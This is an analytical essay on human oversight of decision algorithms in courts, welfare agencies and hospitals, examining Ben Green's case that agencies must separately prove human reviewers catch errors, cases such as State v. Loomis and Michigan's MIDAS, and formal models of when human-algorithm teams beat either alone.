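# Trustworthy Algorithms and Human Oversight: Why the Joint Decision Needs Its Own Evidence

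## What is being trusted: the algorithm or the joint decision?

Courts, government agencies and hospitals use algorithms to help make decisions about people, such as whether to release a defendant before trial, whether to investigate a family for child neglect, or whether a brain scan shows a bleed. When the stakes are high, a judge, social worker or doctor usually sees the algorithm's output and makes the final decision. This is the joint decision, and its quality depends on both how good the output is and what the person does with it.

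At a bail hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge chooses between a signature bond, which lets an arrested person go without depositing any money, and cash bail, which the person must deposit with the court to be free before trial. In some hearings the judge also receives a Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a set of scores for the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. The scores are calculated from nine factors that cover age and criminal history but not race or gender. A fixed formula combines the scores with local considerations, such as the jurisdiction's resources and tolerance for risk, to recommend either cash bail or a signature bond. The judge is free to ignore the recommendation.

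Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a trial in which chance determined whether the judge saw the PSA. The hearings without the PSA show how the judge performed alone, and the hearings with it show how the judge performed with the tool. The performance of the tool alone is hypothetical, because a judge made every decision about release and cash bail in Dane County. But the researchers could calculate what the formula recommended in every case and ask how those recommendations would have fared as decisions.

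A good result on one of these does not guarantee a good result on the others. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, explains why. A tool can predict reoffending better than chance but no better than judges do. Even a tool that outperforms judges in a head-to-head comparison may not improve their decisions when they receive its output as advice, and a very accurate recommendation changes little if judges routinely disregard it.

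### Standalone performance and trustworthiness

Standalone performance is how accurate and fair an algorithm's outputs are when researchers test it without a human user. Simple accuracy, the share of correct predictions, can mislead. If fewer than 5% of arrested people reoffend, a tool that always predicts "no" is right more than 95% of the time but useless. Researchers therefore often report the area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well a score separates people who reoffend from people who do not, across every possible cut-off between low and high risk. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. One systematic review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found values between 0.64 and 0.73 for six pretrial instruments, including the PSA, so these tools have some predictive power but are far from perfect.

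Fairness is harder to establish because it has several reasonable definitions that conflict. Suppose two groups reoffend at different rates, and a tool's "high risk" label means the same chance of reoffending in both. Except in unusual cases, the tool will then make errors at different rates in the two groups. Someone has to decide which kind of equality matters more, and testing the software can't settle that question.

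Ben Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, sets a broader standard, which he calls trustworthiness. To meet it, an algorithm must first have passed a rigorous evaluation for its specific task, including evidence that researchers can measure the predicted outcome properly. This evidence is hard to provide because validation studies usually count a new arrest or conviction as reoffending, although many crimes go unreported and arrests depend partly on police resources. Green also requires that the source code, training data and development process be open to inspection. COMPAS, another prominent American risk tool, would have difficulty meeting this requirement because its vendor publishes only limited documentation. Finally, the standard of proof rises with the stakes, so a test that is good enough for a tool that sorts routine paperwork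 may be far too weak for one that influences whether someone goes to jail.

Green distinguishes whether an algorithm provides validated and reliable advice, which is a question for institutions to investigate, from whether the people using it trust it. Users can trust an algorithm more than the evidence warrants. In a study Green cites, London police using live facial recognition judged the computer's matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. Users can also trust an algorithm too little, as when a judge dismisses a score that has passed every reasonable test. Even when an algorithm deserves trust, Green also wants evidence about the people who will use it and the decisions they will make with it.

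### What the person has to do

Green uses "human oversight" to mean human judgment on a particular algorithmic output, with the power to accept, change or reject it. Other writers use the term more broadly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) includes the system designer who watches for falling accuracy across many scans and retrains the model, and the hospital compliance officer who orders such retraining after reading patient reports. Those activities matter, but they don't provide a human review of the output for the patient being scanned. Institutional oversight, Green's proposed alternative, doesn't provide one either. It requires an agency to justify an algorithm with evidence and win public approval before using it.

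Oversight of individual outputs takes several forms, and the person's job differs a good deal between them.

The Dane County judge receives advice before deciding. She has to form a view of the whole case and give the score a sensible weight within it, but the advice can shape that view. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, makes this point about decision-support tools in general in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It gives the example of Durham Constabulary in England, which in 2017 deployed a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers still formally chose between custody and rehabilitation, but in practice they often followed the tool's recommendation.

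An official who reviews a proposed decision starts from a finished answer. For example, the system may have already labelled a benefit claim as fraudulent, and the official has to compare the label with the file, then confirm, change or reject it before it takes effect. This task is narrower than weighing advice and easier to do badly, because clicking to agree takes less effort than arguing for a different decision. The UK Information Commissioner's Office, in guidance that Green quotes, holds that a decision is still automated if a human has merely "rubber-stamped" it.

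Monitoring works differently, because most outputs take effect without anyone intervening. The operator has to notice when something has gone wrong and step in quickly enough to matter. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) lists overriding, suspending and disregarding an output as the basic interventions. It also recommends a maximum workload for each shift and formal authority for operators to halt an entire system without fear of reprisal. Operators cannot count on the system to report a problem, because automated systems often cannot reliably assess the limits of their own capabilities, as the EDPS warns in its 2025 paper. Gaube and colleagues add that an overseer needs both the understanding to recognise when to act and enough control to do so.

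Human review after a complaint begins when the person affected by an automated decision already in force asks an official to reconsider it. Twelve of the laws and bills in Green's survey of oversight policies explicitly include this right. The reviewer re-examines one case, often with more time than an operator on shift would have. But the reviewer sees only the cases that people bring. Green points out that many people lack the knowledge or means to bring one, and that those who do may live with the harm until the review is over. The cases are probably also skewed towards wrongful refusals, because a family wrongly granted a benefit has no reason to complain.

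### Better than the person, or better than both?

Suppose a person alone decides 80% of cases correctly, an algorithm alone decides 90% correctly, and the person using the algorithm decides 88% correctly. The joint decisions are 8 percentage points more accurate than the person's alone, which is called augmentation. Synergy, which some researchers call complementarity, requires the joint decisions to be more accurate than both the person's alone and the algorithm's alone, and here they are 2 points less accurate than the algorithm's.

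Over 1,000 cases, the person alone would make 200 mistakes, the algorithm alone 100, and the two together 120. An agency can truthfully announce 80 fewer mistakes than under its old arrangement, but a critic can correctly object that full automation would make 20 fewer still.

Whether to compare the joint decision with people alone or with the better of the person and the AI depends on the alternatives. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) accept that augmentation, where the combination beats people alone, is a useful measure when legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. They also argue that most people who discuss the potential of these combinations implicitly expect synergy, where the combination beats both, since otherwise one could just use the better of the two. In a bird-classification experiment they describe, people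 alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. However, in *AutoAnalysis*, a self-updating review of experiments with generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found that combinations on average beat people alone but fell short of the better of the two.

In the 88% example, the person must have changed more of the algorithm's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The accuracy of the joint decision depends on how many right answers the person keeps and how many wrong ones the person corrects. Two opposite habits can lower it. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated output, or on the absence of one, with too little checking. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even where it is better than one's own judgment. The same person may well show both, on different days or in different kinds of cases.

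The override rate is the share of all cases in which the person departs from the algorithm's output, rightly or wrongly. It is the most readily available statistic, but it is not enough to tell which habit is at work. When the Dane County judge had the PSA, the override rate was 24.5%. In the hearings without it, the judge's decision differed from the unseen recommendation in 30.1% of cases, according to Ben-Michael and colleagues, so seeing the recommendation raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points. To judge whether those extra agreements were improvements, one would need to know how the released defendants behaved and how the others would have behaved if released. A high override rate is good news if the tool is often wrong and the person can tell when, but it may be a sign of aversion if the tool is good.

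### Why keep a person in the decision

If the algorithm alone would make fewer mistakes, an agency might reasonably ask why a person should be involved. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list nine roles that lawmakers might want a human to play, including slowing a process down and preserving jobs. Most official justifications are that a person can catch errors, weigh individual circumstances and answer for the result.

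Michigan's unemployment agency shows why an algorithm's errors need to be caught. It used a system called MIDAS to identify fraud. Without human involvement, MIDAS flagged people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not monitor, and, if no reply came, charged them with fraud and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found an error rate of 93%. Where a human reviewer took part, 44% of the fraud findings were wrong. After a class action, the state committed to involving a person in every fraud determination. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so the drop is only a rough indication of what the reviewers achieved, but nearly half of the accusations that involved a reviewer were still false. Under the EDPS checklist, a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm has a deficient design, and nobody should put it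 into production until the risks are under control.

Even an algorithm that works exactly as its designers intended may not account for an individual's circumstances. Crootof and colleagues imagine a tool that estimates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. That assumption is fine for most patients but not for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, and a doctor who knows the patient can adjust for this. Green raises the same concern about public administration, where judges, teachers and social workers have to treat like cases alike and also respond to the person in front of them. An algorithm applies rules fixed in advance, which helps with consistency but makes it harder to respond to situations their designers did not foresee.

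Dyevre and Shahvaroughi express the trade-off in symbols. The tool's prediction is f(X), a function of recorded facts X such as age and prior convictions. The judge's prediction is g(X, U, ε), where U stands for relevant things the data do not contain, such as an expression of remorse or a gang tattoo, and ε stands for noise, such as the judge's fatigue or a defendant's demeanour. A human decision-maker brings in both U and ε, and the hope behind individual treatment is that U improves the prediction more than ε worsens it. Whether that holds in a given courtroom is an empirical question. The final decision may also reflect aims other than prediction, such as deterrence or just punishment.

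Answerability has less to do with getting the decision right. Someone who loses a benefit or goes to jail can reasonably expect an official to give reasons and to take the blame if the reasons were bad. But a person can be answerable without having much control. In 2017 the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another vessel, and ten sailors died. The ship's new navigation system was prone to errors, and the captain had switched it to manual mode without knowing that this removed safeguards against accidental transfers of steering control. The Navy charged the captain with homicide. According to the account that Crootof and colleagues cite, nobody responsible for developing or deploying the technology faced any known consequences.

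These reasons set different standards for success. A lawmaker may want a human in the decision even if that makes it less accurate, and the 20 extra mistakes per 1,000 in the example above could be acceptable if the aim is to have a named official who must explain the decision. They are much harder to defend if the agency put the official there to catch the algorithm's mistakes.

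## Why must human oversight be shown separately?

Green argues that an agency relying on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes has to show that this safeguard works, and that no test of the software alone can show it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments allow algorithms into high-stakes decisions, including algorithms they would not trust to act alone, on the ground that a person will catch the errors.
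2. That ground is sound only if people can catch the errors.
3. Tests of the algorithm by itself do not reveal whether they can, and most research on how people use algorithms suggests that they cannot.
4. If they cannot, oversight leaves the harm in place, makes a flawed tool easier to adopt and moves the blame to whoever was operating it.
5. Before adopting a tool, an agency should therefore have to produce evidence about the people and their decisions as well as about the algorithm.

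The third premise makes a logical point and a claim about research findings. The logical point is hard to dispute, since a test with no human user can't show what a user would do. The conclusion may not need the claim about findings, which is easier to dispute.

### What the policies assume

Green collected 41 documents: 23 passed or proposed laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten manuals, policies and court rulings on controversial American risk tools. These tools included criminal risk assessments and the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which predicts how likely the authorities are to remove a child from home within two years. He sorted the documents by the principle each one emphasised.

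Twenty of them, all laws or bills, restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. The best known is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to such decisions when the effects are legal or similarly significant. Read literally, the restriction doesn't apply if a person is even nominally involved, so an agency has an incentive to add a token reviewer. The restriction also misses many of the uses that have drawn public protest, such as those in courts and child welfare, where a person usually makes the final decision already.

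Another 14 documents stress human discretion. Canada's directive on automated decision-making requires a human to make the final decision when the likely impact is high. The developer of the PSA, the tool used in Dane County, emphasises that judges do not have to follow it. Allegheny County's child welfare department claimed that its tool had "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because staff were willing to use their own discretion. Green objects that people with discretion often follow wrong advice and reject good advice. Judges in several American jurisdictions have frequently overridden recommendations to release defendants, which increased detention.

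The remaining seven documents call for "meaningful" human input. None defines it precisely, but they suggest that the reviewer should have authority to disagree, understand how the algorithm works, and weigh all the relevant information instead of depending on the algorithm's output. Green replies that officials in most high-stakes settings already have the authority to disagree, and that this has not improved their decisions. Explaining an algorithm's output has generally not helped people use it well, and has sometimes made them trust wrong outputs more. Automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the output.

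*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) condenses this to the claim that oversight policies work as rubber stamps in practice. That describes the token reviewer but not the judges who kept overriding recommendations to release. Green argues more broadly that the policies lack empirical support, whether people intervene too little or in the wrong cases. At the time, he found no policy that required an evaluation of the people and the algorithm together before deployment.

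### Two things to prove

When a tool will not act alone, Green argues that proving the tool itself trustworthy is not enough. There must also be evidence "that people can oversee the algorithm" and that bringing it into the decision "will improve outcomes". Staged tests must provide both kinds of evidence before the tool is adopted. The standard for improvement depends on the decision, but accuracy and fairness are common ones.

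Outcomes can improve without effective oversight. In the earlier example, a person alone made 800 correct decisions in 1,000 and the tool made 900. If a benefits officer approves every output, correct decisions rise by 100, but the officer catches none of the tool's 100 errors. An agency that promised the public a human check would not have provided one.

Even with effective oversight, a tool can also make outcomes worse than they would be without it. Suppose a more skilled group of officers gets 900 of 1,000 cases right unaided, and the agency gives them a cheap tool that gets 700 right. They correct 200 of its 300 errors and spoil 20 of its right answers, so 880 of the final decisions are correct. These officers are good overseers by most standards, since they fixed two-thirds of the errors and spoiled few right answers. The agency would still have made 20 fewer mistakes without the tool.

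An agency that has evidence only of better outcomes can defend using the tool, but not calling the officer a safeguard. Evidence that officers catch errors would support that description, but would not by itself explain why the agency gave them the tool.

### Checking a machine that does the job better

The reason for expecting oversight to fail is much older than today's algorithms. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes it in automated industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. A company installs an automatic control system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to monitor whether it is working properly.

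If engineers can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it faster than a person, using more factors and more exact criteria. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the company automated the decision because human judgment was not good enough, the operator has no clear basis for judging the results, which is why Bainbridge called this "an impossible task".

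She also described how monitoring weakens an operator's attention and skills. When very little happens on a display, even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching it for more than about half an hour. Skills fade without practice, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may be inexperienced by the time the system fails. She worried that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. The most reliable systems might need the most operator training, because their operators would rarely have to intervene.

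Green applies the argument to government. Agencies adopt algorithms because the algorithms predict more accurately than staff do, then ask the same staff to check the predictions. The staff often can't see how the algorithm reached them. He adds that evaluating a prediction is harder than making one.

The comparison with industrial plants is imperfect. A plant operator watches a panel for a rare fault, whereas a judge has a file, some time to read it and a risk score that is wrong fairly often. You can also correct someone who is better than you overall if you know something they don't.

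In the earlier example, the officer gets 80% of cases right alone and the tool gets 90% right. If each case has two possible answers and the officer's errors are unrelated to the tool's, then in 1,000 cases the officer would be right in 80 of the 100 that the tool gets wrong, but wrong in 180 of the 900 that it gets right. The tool would therefore be right in more than twice as many of their 260 disagreements as the officer. Overriding the tool every time they disagree would leave the officer with 800 correct decisions, compared with the tool's 900. The officer improves on the tool only by recognising which disagreements to act on, perhaps because the file contains a fact that the tool did not use.

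People's ability to recognise those cases will vary with the task and the information they have. Bainbridge's irony is a good reason to test this ability, but it doesn't prove that people lack it. She proposed remedies, including alarms, simulator practice, regular periods of manual control and computers that make decisions by methods a person can follow. Green is sceptical that training and design could fully solve the problem, but calls how much they could help an "open empirical question".

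### *State v. Loomis*

Green's main example of a court relying on human discretion to make a doubtful tool acceptable is *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (Supreme Court of Wisconsin, 2016). Prosecutors said Loomis drove the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent.

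The pre-sentence report included COMPAS scores that put Loomis at high risk on all three scales: pretrial, general and violent reoffending. The report warned that the scores were not intended to determine the severity of a sentence or whether an offender went to prison. The sentencing judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community, and ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. The two consecutive sentences came to 11 years, six of them in initial confinement.

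Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS violated his right to due process, partly because its vendor kept secret how the tool weighed different factors. The court disagreed but set conditions on its use. Judges may not use a score to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and they may not treat it as the deciding factor in whether the offender can be supervised safely in the community. They must explain the other factors that independently support the sentence. Reports containing the scores must carry written warnings, including one that some studies had questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately classified minority offenders as higher risk.

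Green sees a contradiction in using a risk tool but not allowing it to change any decisions. The tool can improve decisions only by changing some of them, so under that restriction there is no reason to use it.

Whether this is right depends on what "determine" means. If a score determines a sentence whenever the sentence would have been different without it, the court's conditions prevent the score from affecting any sentence. But a judge can also give a score limited weight, so that it can tip a close case but can't decide one by itself. For example, the seriousness of a crime and the offender's record might justify either of two sentences, and the score could help the judge choose between them. Other factors would then independently support the sentence, even though the score affected the choice. Chief Justice Roggensack's concurring opinion fits this reading. She wrote that judges may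 consider COMPAS alongside other factors but may not rely on it, which she took to mean depending on it.

The court also expected scores to have some effect, since it allowed judges to use them when diverting low-risk offenders from prison to an alternative. Calling the whole ruling contradictory is therefore too strong, although that permission fits poorly with the ban on using scores to determine who goes to prison. The court's treatment of Loomis's own sentence comes much closer to what Green describes. The court upheld the sentence largely because the sentencing judge had later said that it "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS.

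A judge can say that sincerely and be mistaken. Green cites studies in which an algorithm changed how people made decisions without their realising it. In Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, the legal scholar Christopher Slobogin predicted that, other things being equal, a high score would make a minimum sentence much less likely, whatever the court's instructions.

I think the warnings are a bigger weakness than the alleged contradiction.

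A judge who reads that COMPAS may overstate the risk of minority defendants still does not know whether the score in front of her is too high, or by how much. Justice Abrahamson, who joined the majority, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was "a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked at oral argument how the tool worked and received few answers, and the court had refused a brief from the vendor. New York had found the tool's accuracy satisfactory, but Wisconsin had not yet completed a validation study on its own population. The court cited no evidence that judges could make up for this missing information by adjusting how much weight they gave a score.

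### Who takes the blame

Green also argues that oversight policies protect the people who chose the algorithm. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed the investigators. The police chief also blamed the investigation and said the technology had not failed. The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible.

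Elish (2019) named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A moral crumple zone forms when people wrongly place responsibility on someone who had limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator, as EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, explains. Elish drew the idea from high-profile accidents and their media coverage, which can show that the pattern occurs but not how common it is.

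Recent experiments give it some support. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) compared teams of two people with teams of one person and an AI, described as doing identical tasks. Participants shifted responsibility onto the human in the mixed team, although earlier research had suggested that people readily blame algorithms for errors. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a support system left human overseers with six, four, two or one possible interventions. Having fewer options did not change how responsible they judged the AI and its developer to be.

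Neither experiment tested whether an oversight policy causes the shift, or whether it leads to real punishment, so the evidence for that part of the charge still comes mainly from individual cases. The argument for requiring evidence is easier to defend, because it is unfair to discipline an official for missing an error if nobody has checked that a person in that position could have caught it. Green would still hold operators responsible, but less so where the agency should not have been using the tool or could not reasonably have expected them to oversee it.

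### Where the burden of proof lies

Green says that the "vast majority" of research finds people unable to oversee algorithms reliably. He explains how he gathered the policies, but he describes no comparable search for the studies and doesn't count how many support or contradict this finding. For the claim that people typically depart from an algorithm at the wrong moments, he cites four papers, all from 2019, two of which he co-wrote, and adds field studies of judges. He gives only half a sentence to an evaluation in Allegheny County, which found that staff overrode many erroneous scores. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), by researchers in psychology, law, philosophy and computer science, describes the findings as mixed.

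His evidence is also ageing. Much of it concerns risk scores and older forms of automation, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the usual models of oversight assume a classifier that gives its output to a person. The 2026 review by Vaccaro and colleagues also found that joint decisions were better on average than those of people alone, which makes general pessimism about outcomes harder to sustain.

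If oversight works well in some settings and badly in others, even a reliable average would be little help in predicting how it will work in a particular office. A poor average would be weak evidence that oversight will fail there, and even weaker evidence that it will succeed. Yet an agency assumes it will succeed when it adopts a tool without testing the people who will use it.

Green proposes assuming by default that oversight is "likely to be ineffective, unless proven otherwise". The findings are too mixed to support that as a prediction. Green responds to the uncertainty by placing the burden of proof on the agency that offers oversight as a safeguard, and this rule doesn't depend on the prediction. Similarly, a factory that justifies a dangerous machine by pointing to its alarm should have to test the alarm, even if most alarms work.

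Zhang (2025) argues in *Nirvana AI Governance* that the unreliability of AI is not enough to justify human oversight, because one still has to examine whether human involvement would produce a better outcome. Zhang compares skipping this step to assuming that the grass is greener on the other side of the fence because it is poor on this side.

The same objection applies to refusing a tool. An agency that rejects one for lack of evidence may go back to relying on officials whose unaided decisions are also untested, and who may make more mistakes. Green answers that the agency need not keep the status quo, because it can pursue other reforms. But those reforms take time, and people remain subject to the old decisions in the meantime. He limits this problem by applying the requirement only when the stakes are above a certain threshold.

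Requiring separate evidence of human oversight is easiest to justify when the agency would not use the tool without a reviewer, because its case then depends on what the reviewer can do. An agency that keeps an official in the decision only to give reasons and answer for the result needs less evidence that the official catches errors. It still has to show that the tool improves decisions, and it can't tell the people affected that someone is checking for mistakes.

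## How can an accurate algorithm produce worse joint decisions?

Suppose every case has a right answer, yes or no. Three quantities then fix the accuracy of the joint decisions. One is the algorithm's own accuracy, a. The retention rate, r, is the share of the cases the algorithm gets right in which the final decision is also right. The correction rate, c, is the share of the cases it gets wrong in which the final decision is right. A final decision can be right because the person kept a right answer or because the person fixed a wrong one, so:

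joint accuracy = a·r + (1 − a)·c

The formula follows from the definitions, so it holds for any person using any tool. It doesn't predict r or c, though, so somebody has to measure them.

The invented benefits officer from the earlier sections gets 80% of cases right alone, and her tool gets 90% right. If she keeps 95% of the tool's right answers and corrects 30% of its wrong ones, then in 1,000 cases she keeps 855 of its 900 right answers and corrects 30 of its 100 wrong ones. Their joint accuracy is 88.5%, which is better than her 80% alone but worse than the tool's 90%.

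She may look like a careful reviewer, since she rarely spoils a right answer and catches nearly a third of the errors. But there are nine times as many right answers to spoil as wrong ones to fix, so her 5% slip costs 45 cases and her 30% catch gains only 30. She adds to the tool only if she fixes more cases than she spoils, which means (1 − a)·c must be larger than a·(1 − r). Rearranged, the condition is:

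c / (1 − r) > a / (1 − a)

A reviewer improves on the tool's accuracy only if the ratio of her rejection rate for wrong answers to her rejection rate for right ones exceeds the odds that the tool is right. At 90% accuracy, those odds are 9 to 1, so the ratio must exceed 9. She rejects 30% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones, a ratio of 6. If she still rejected 5% of the right answers, she would have to catch more than 45% of the wrong ones.

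When there are only two possible answers, the condition is simply that more than half of her overrides must be right. Here she overrides 75 times and is right in 30 of them. At the same override rate of 7.5%, joint accuracy would be 97.5% if every override were right and 82.5% if every one were wrong.

### Reviewing a very accurate system

A tool that is 98% accurate makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases. To improve on its accuracy, a reviewer must catch its errors at more than 49 times the rate at which she spoils its right answers. If she spoils 5% of the right answers, she loses 49 of them, and joint accuracy would be 95.1% even if she caught all 20 errors. If she catches half of the errors, she must spoil fewer than 10 of the 980 right answers to improve on the tool.

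A conscientious reviewer can lower accuracy more than a lazy one. If she always acts on her own view, accuracy falls to her own level, whereas approving everything leaves it at 98%. Telling staff to "exercise independent judgment" is therefore risky when the tool is this good. It is safer for them to look for facts that settle a case, such as a file that belongs to a different person.

The analysis so far treats every mistake as equally bad, which is often wrong. Suppose a tool clears 1,000 brain scans and 20 of the patients have a bleed. A radiologist who catches 10 of the bleeds but sends 49 healthy patients for a second look lowers the accuracy from 98% to 94.1%. Most patients would still want her there. She flags 50% of the patients with bleeds and 5% of the healthy ones, a ratio of 10. That ratio has to exceed 49 for her to improve accuracy, but only 4.9 for her to reduce total harm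 if a missed bleed is ten times as bad as a needless second look. An agency that keeps a reviewer for this reason should be able to say which mistakes it wants fewer of, and how many of the other kind it will accept in return.

### A better algorithm and a worse team

When an agency replaces its tool with a more accurate one, a rises, but r and c may change too. The figures below are invented.

| | Older tool | Newer tool |
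|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's accuracy (a) | 90% | 94% |
| Retention rate (r) | 97% | 95% |
| Correction rate (c) | 40% | 5% |
| Right answers kept, per 1,000 cases | 873 | 893 |
| Wrong answers fixed, per 1,000 cases | 40 | 3 |
| Joint accuracy | 91.3% | 89.6% |

For every 1,000 cases, staff using the newer tool accept 20 more correct answers but fix 37 fewer wrong ones, so the agency makes 17 more mistakes than it did before the upgrade.

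The correction rate might collapse like this if people had learned where the old tool fails and the new one fails somewhere else. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor with a system that is 95% accurate at predicting which patients will return to hospital. After a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but errs on elderly patients, and she doesn't know about the new errors. As an invented illustration, suppose she never changes a correct prediction, and that she corrected 40 of the old system's 50 errors per 1,000 patients but corrects only 2 of the new system's 20. Her correct decisions per 1,000 patients fall from 990 to 982.

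Bansal and colleagues tested the idea with an online game. Workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Accepting its advice earned them 4 cents if it was right and cost them 16 cents if it was wrong. They could instead compute the answer, which was always correct but earned nothing. The researchers set the true labels at random, so workers could not get better at the task itself. They could make money only by learning when the AI failed, for instance on blue squares.

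Halfway through the 150 rounds, the AI's accuracy rose to 85%. Some workers got an update that only removed errors, and their results improved. For example, an AI that used to fail on all blue squares might now fail only on small blue squares. Other workers got an equally accurate update that made errors on cases the AI used to get right. They did worse than workers who had no update at all, because they had to relearn when to trust the AI. Performance later settled, so part of the loss may be temporary. It could last much longer in a bail court or a benefits office, where officials rarely find out within seconds that they were wrong.

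Even a careful developer can produce an update of this kind. When the researchers retrained a model of reoffending on 5,000 cases instead of 200, its AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.72, but it got wrong 28% of the cases that the old model had got right. Few real updates involve 25 times as much data, so the usual disruption is probably smaller. The researchers could also reduce the disruption by penalizing new errors during training, and the first reductions lowered accuracy only slightly.

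Even without an update, the most accurate tool may not be the best one to work with, because some of its accuracy may be of no use to the person. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, model a person who sees a recommendation with a confidence level and either accepts it or solves the case herself. A right decision is worth 1 point, a wrong one costs β points, and solving the case costs λ points in time and effort. If she is right with probability h when she solves a case, she does best to accept whenever the confidence is at least:

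h − λ / (1 + β)

For a person who is always right, with β = 1 and λ = 0.5, the threshold is 75%. Below it she redoes the work, so whether the tool was right doesn't matter. A developer could give up some right answers among those cases to get more confident right answers elsewhere, which would make the tool less accurate but leave the person better off.

A less accurate tool could in principle help people more, but building one proved difficult. The researchers trained models to maximise the expected score of the person and the tool together. On hospital data used to predict deaths, a simple linear model lost 0.4 percentage points of accuracy, while the expected score rose from 0.694 to 0.760. However, the expected score assumes that the model's confidence is accurate. When the researchers scored the decisions by whether they were actually right, the result fell from 0.800 to 0.765. It fell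 on all four real datasets and rose only on artificial ones. The experiments also used a formula for what a rational user would do instead of human participants, so they don't show how often a developer could find a less accurate tool that helps real people more.

### When two judgments can beat one

Retention and correction rates are averages, and both can vary a lot between kinds of case. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022) show in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* that synergy depends on this variation. In their example, doctors grade disease severity from 0 to 5 and miss by 0.75 of a grade on average, while an algorithm misses by 0.50. The patient records are of two equally common kinds, and on each kind the joint error is a weighted average of the doctor's error and the algorithm's.

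| | Doctor's error (kind 1, kind 2) | Algorithm's error (kind 1, kind 2) | Weight on the doctor (kind 1, kind 2) | Average joint error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced reliance | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 90%, 10% | 0.79 |
| Better reliance | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 25%, 75% | 0.53 |
| Better reliance, larger differences | 1.15, 0.35 | 0.20, 0.80 | 25%, 75% | 0.45 |

In the top row, the doctors trust themselves where the algorithm is better and trust the algorithm where they are better, so the joint decisions are worse than either would make alone. Sensible reliance lowers the joint error to 0.53, which is still higher than the algorithm's error. The joint decision has a lower error than the algorithm only in the bottom row, where the doctors rely on it in the same way but their strengths differ more from the algorithm's.

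Donahue and colleagues turn this into a general condition. Let H be the person's average error and A the algorithm's, with A no larger than H. The joint decisions beat both if and only if:

(H − A) × (average weight on the person) < Cov(weight on the person, algorithm's error − person's error)

Cov is the covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. The person's judgment has to get more weight in the cases where the algorithm does badly compared with her, and the better the algorithm is on average, the more closely that weight has to match the algorithm's shortfall. In the lower two rows, the left side is 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.125. The right side is 0.100 in the middle row, which is too small, and 0.175 in the bottom row, which is large enough.

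Synergy is therefore impossible if the algorithm is at least as good as the person on every kind of case, or if the person gives it the same weight every time. Synergy can still occur when both perform poorly on the same cases, as long as the gap in their performance varies enough between kinds of case.

A better average can also hide worse decisions for some kinds of case. In the bottom row, the joint error on the second kind of record is 0.46, compared with 0.35 for the doctors alone. Under the model's assumptions, any team that beats both of its members must do no better than the person alone on at least one kind of case. If the kinds of case correlate with race or income, decisions about one group may get worse even as the average improves.

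These results assume that on any one kind of case the joint error lies between the person's and the algorithm's. That fits someone who chooses one of the two answers or compromises between them. It excludes cases where a doctor looks at a scan again because the algorithm flagged it and finds something both had missed, which is one of the better reasons to give a doctor an algorithm.

Even a person who only chooses between their own answer and the algorithm's has to know when to follow each. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that confidence is not enough to decide this. They assume that the person and the algorithm both give calibrated probabilities, so when one of them gives a 70% chance of yes, the answer is yes in 70% of those cases. A fixed rule then turns the two probabilities into a yes or a no, for example by averaging them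 or by following whichever is further from 50%.

A minimal standard for a joint decision rule is that it should never do worse than the less accurate of the human and the algorithm, whatever the setting. Research shows that the only rules that meet this standard follow the same party essentially every time. Any rule that really combines the two will do worse than both in some possible setting.

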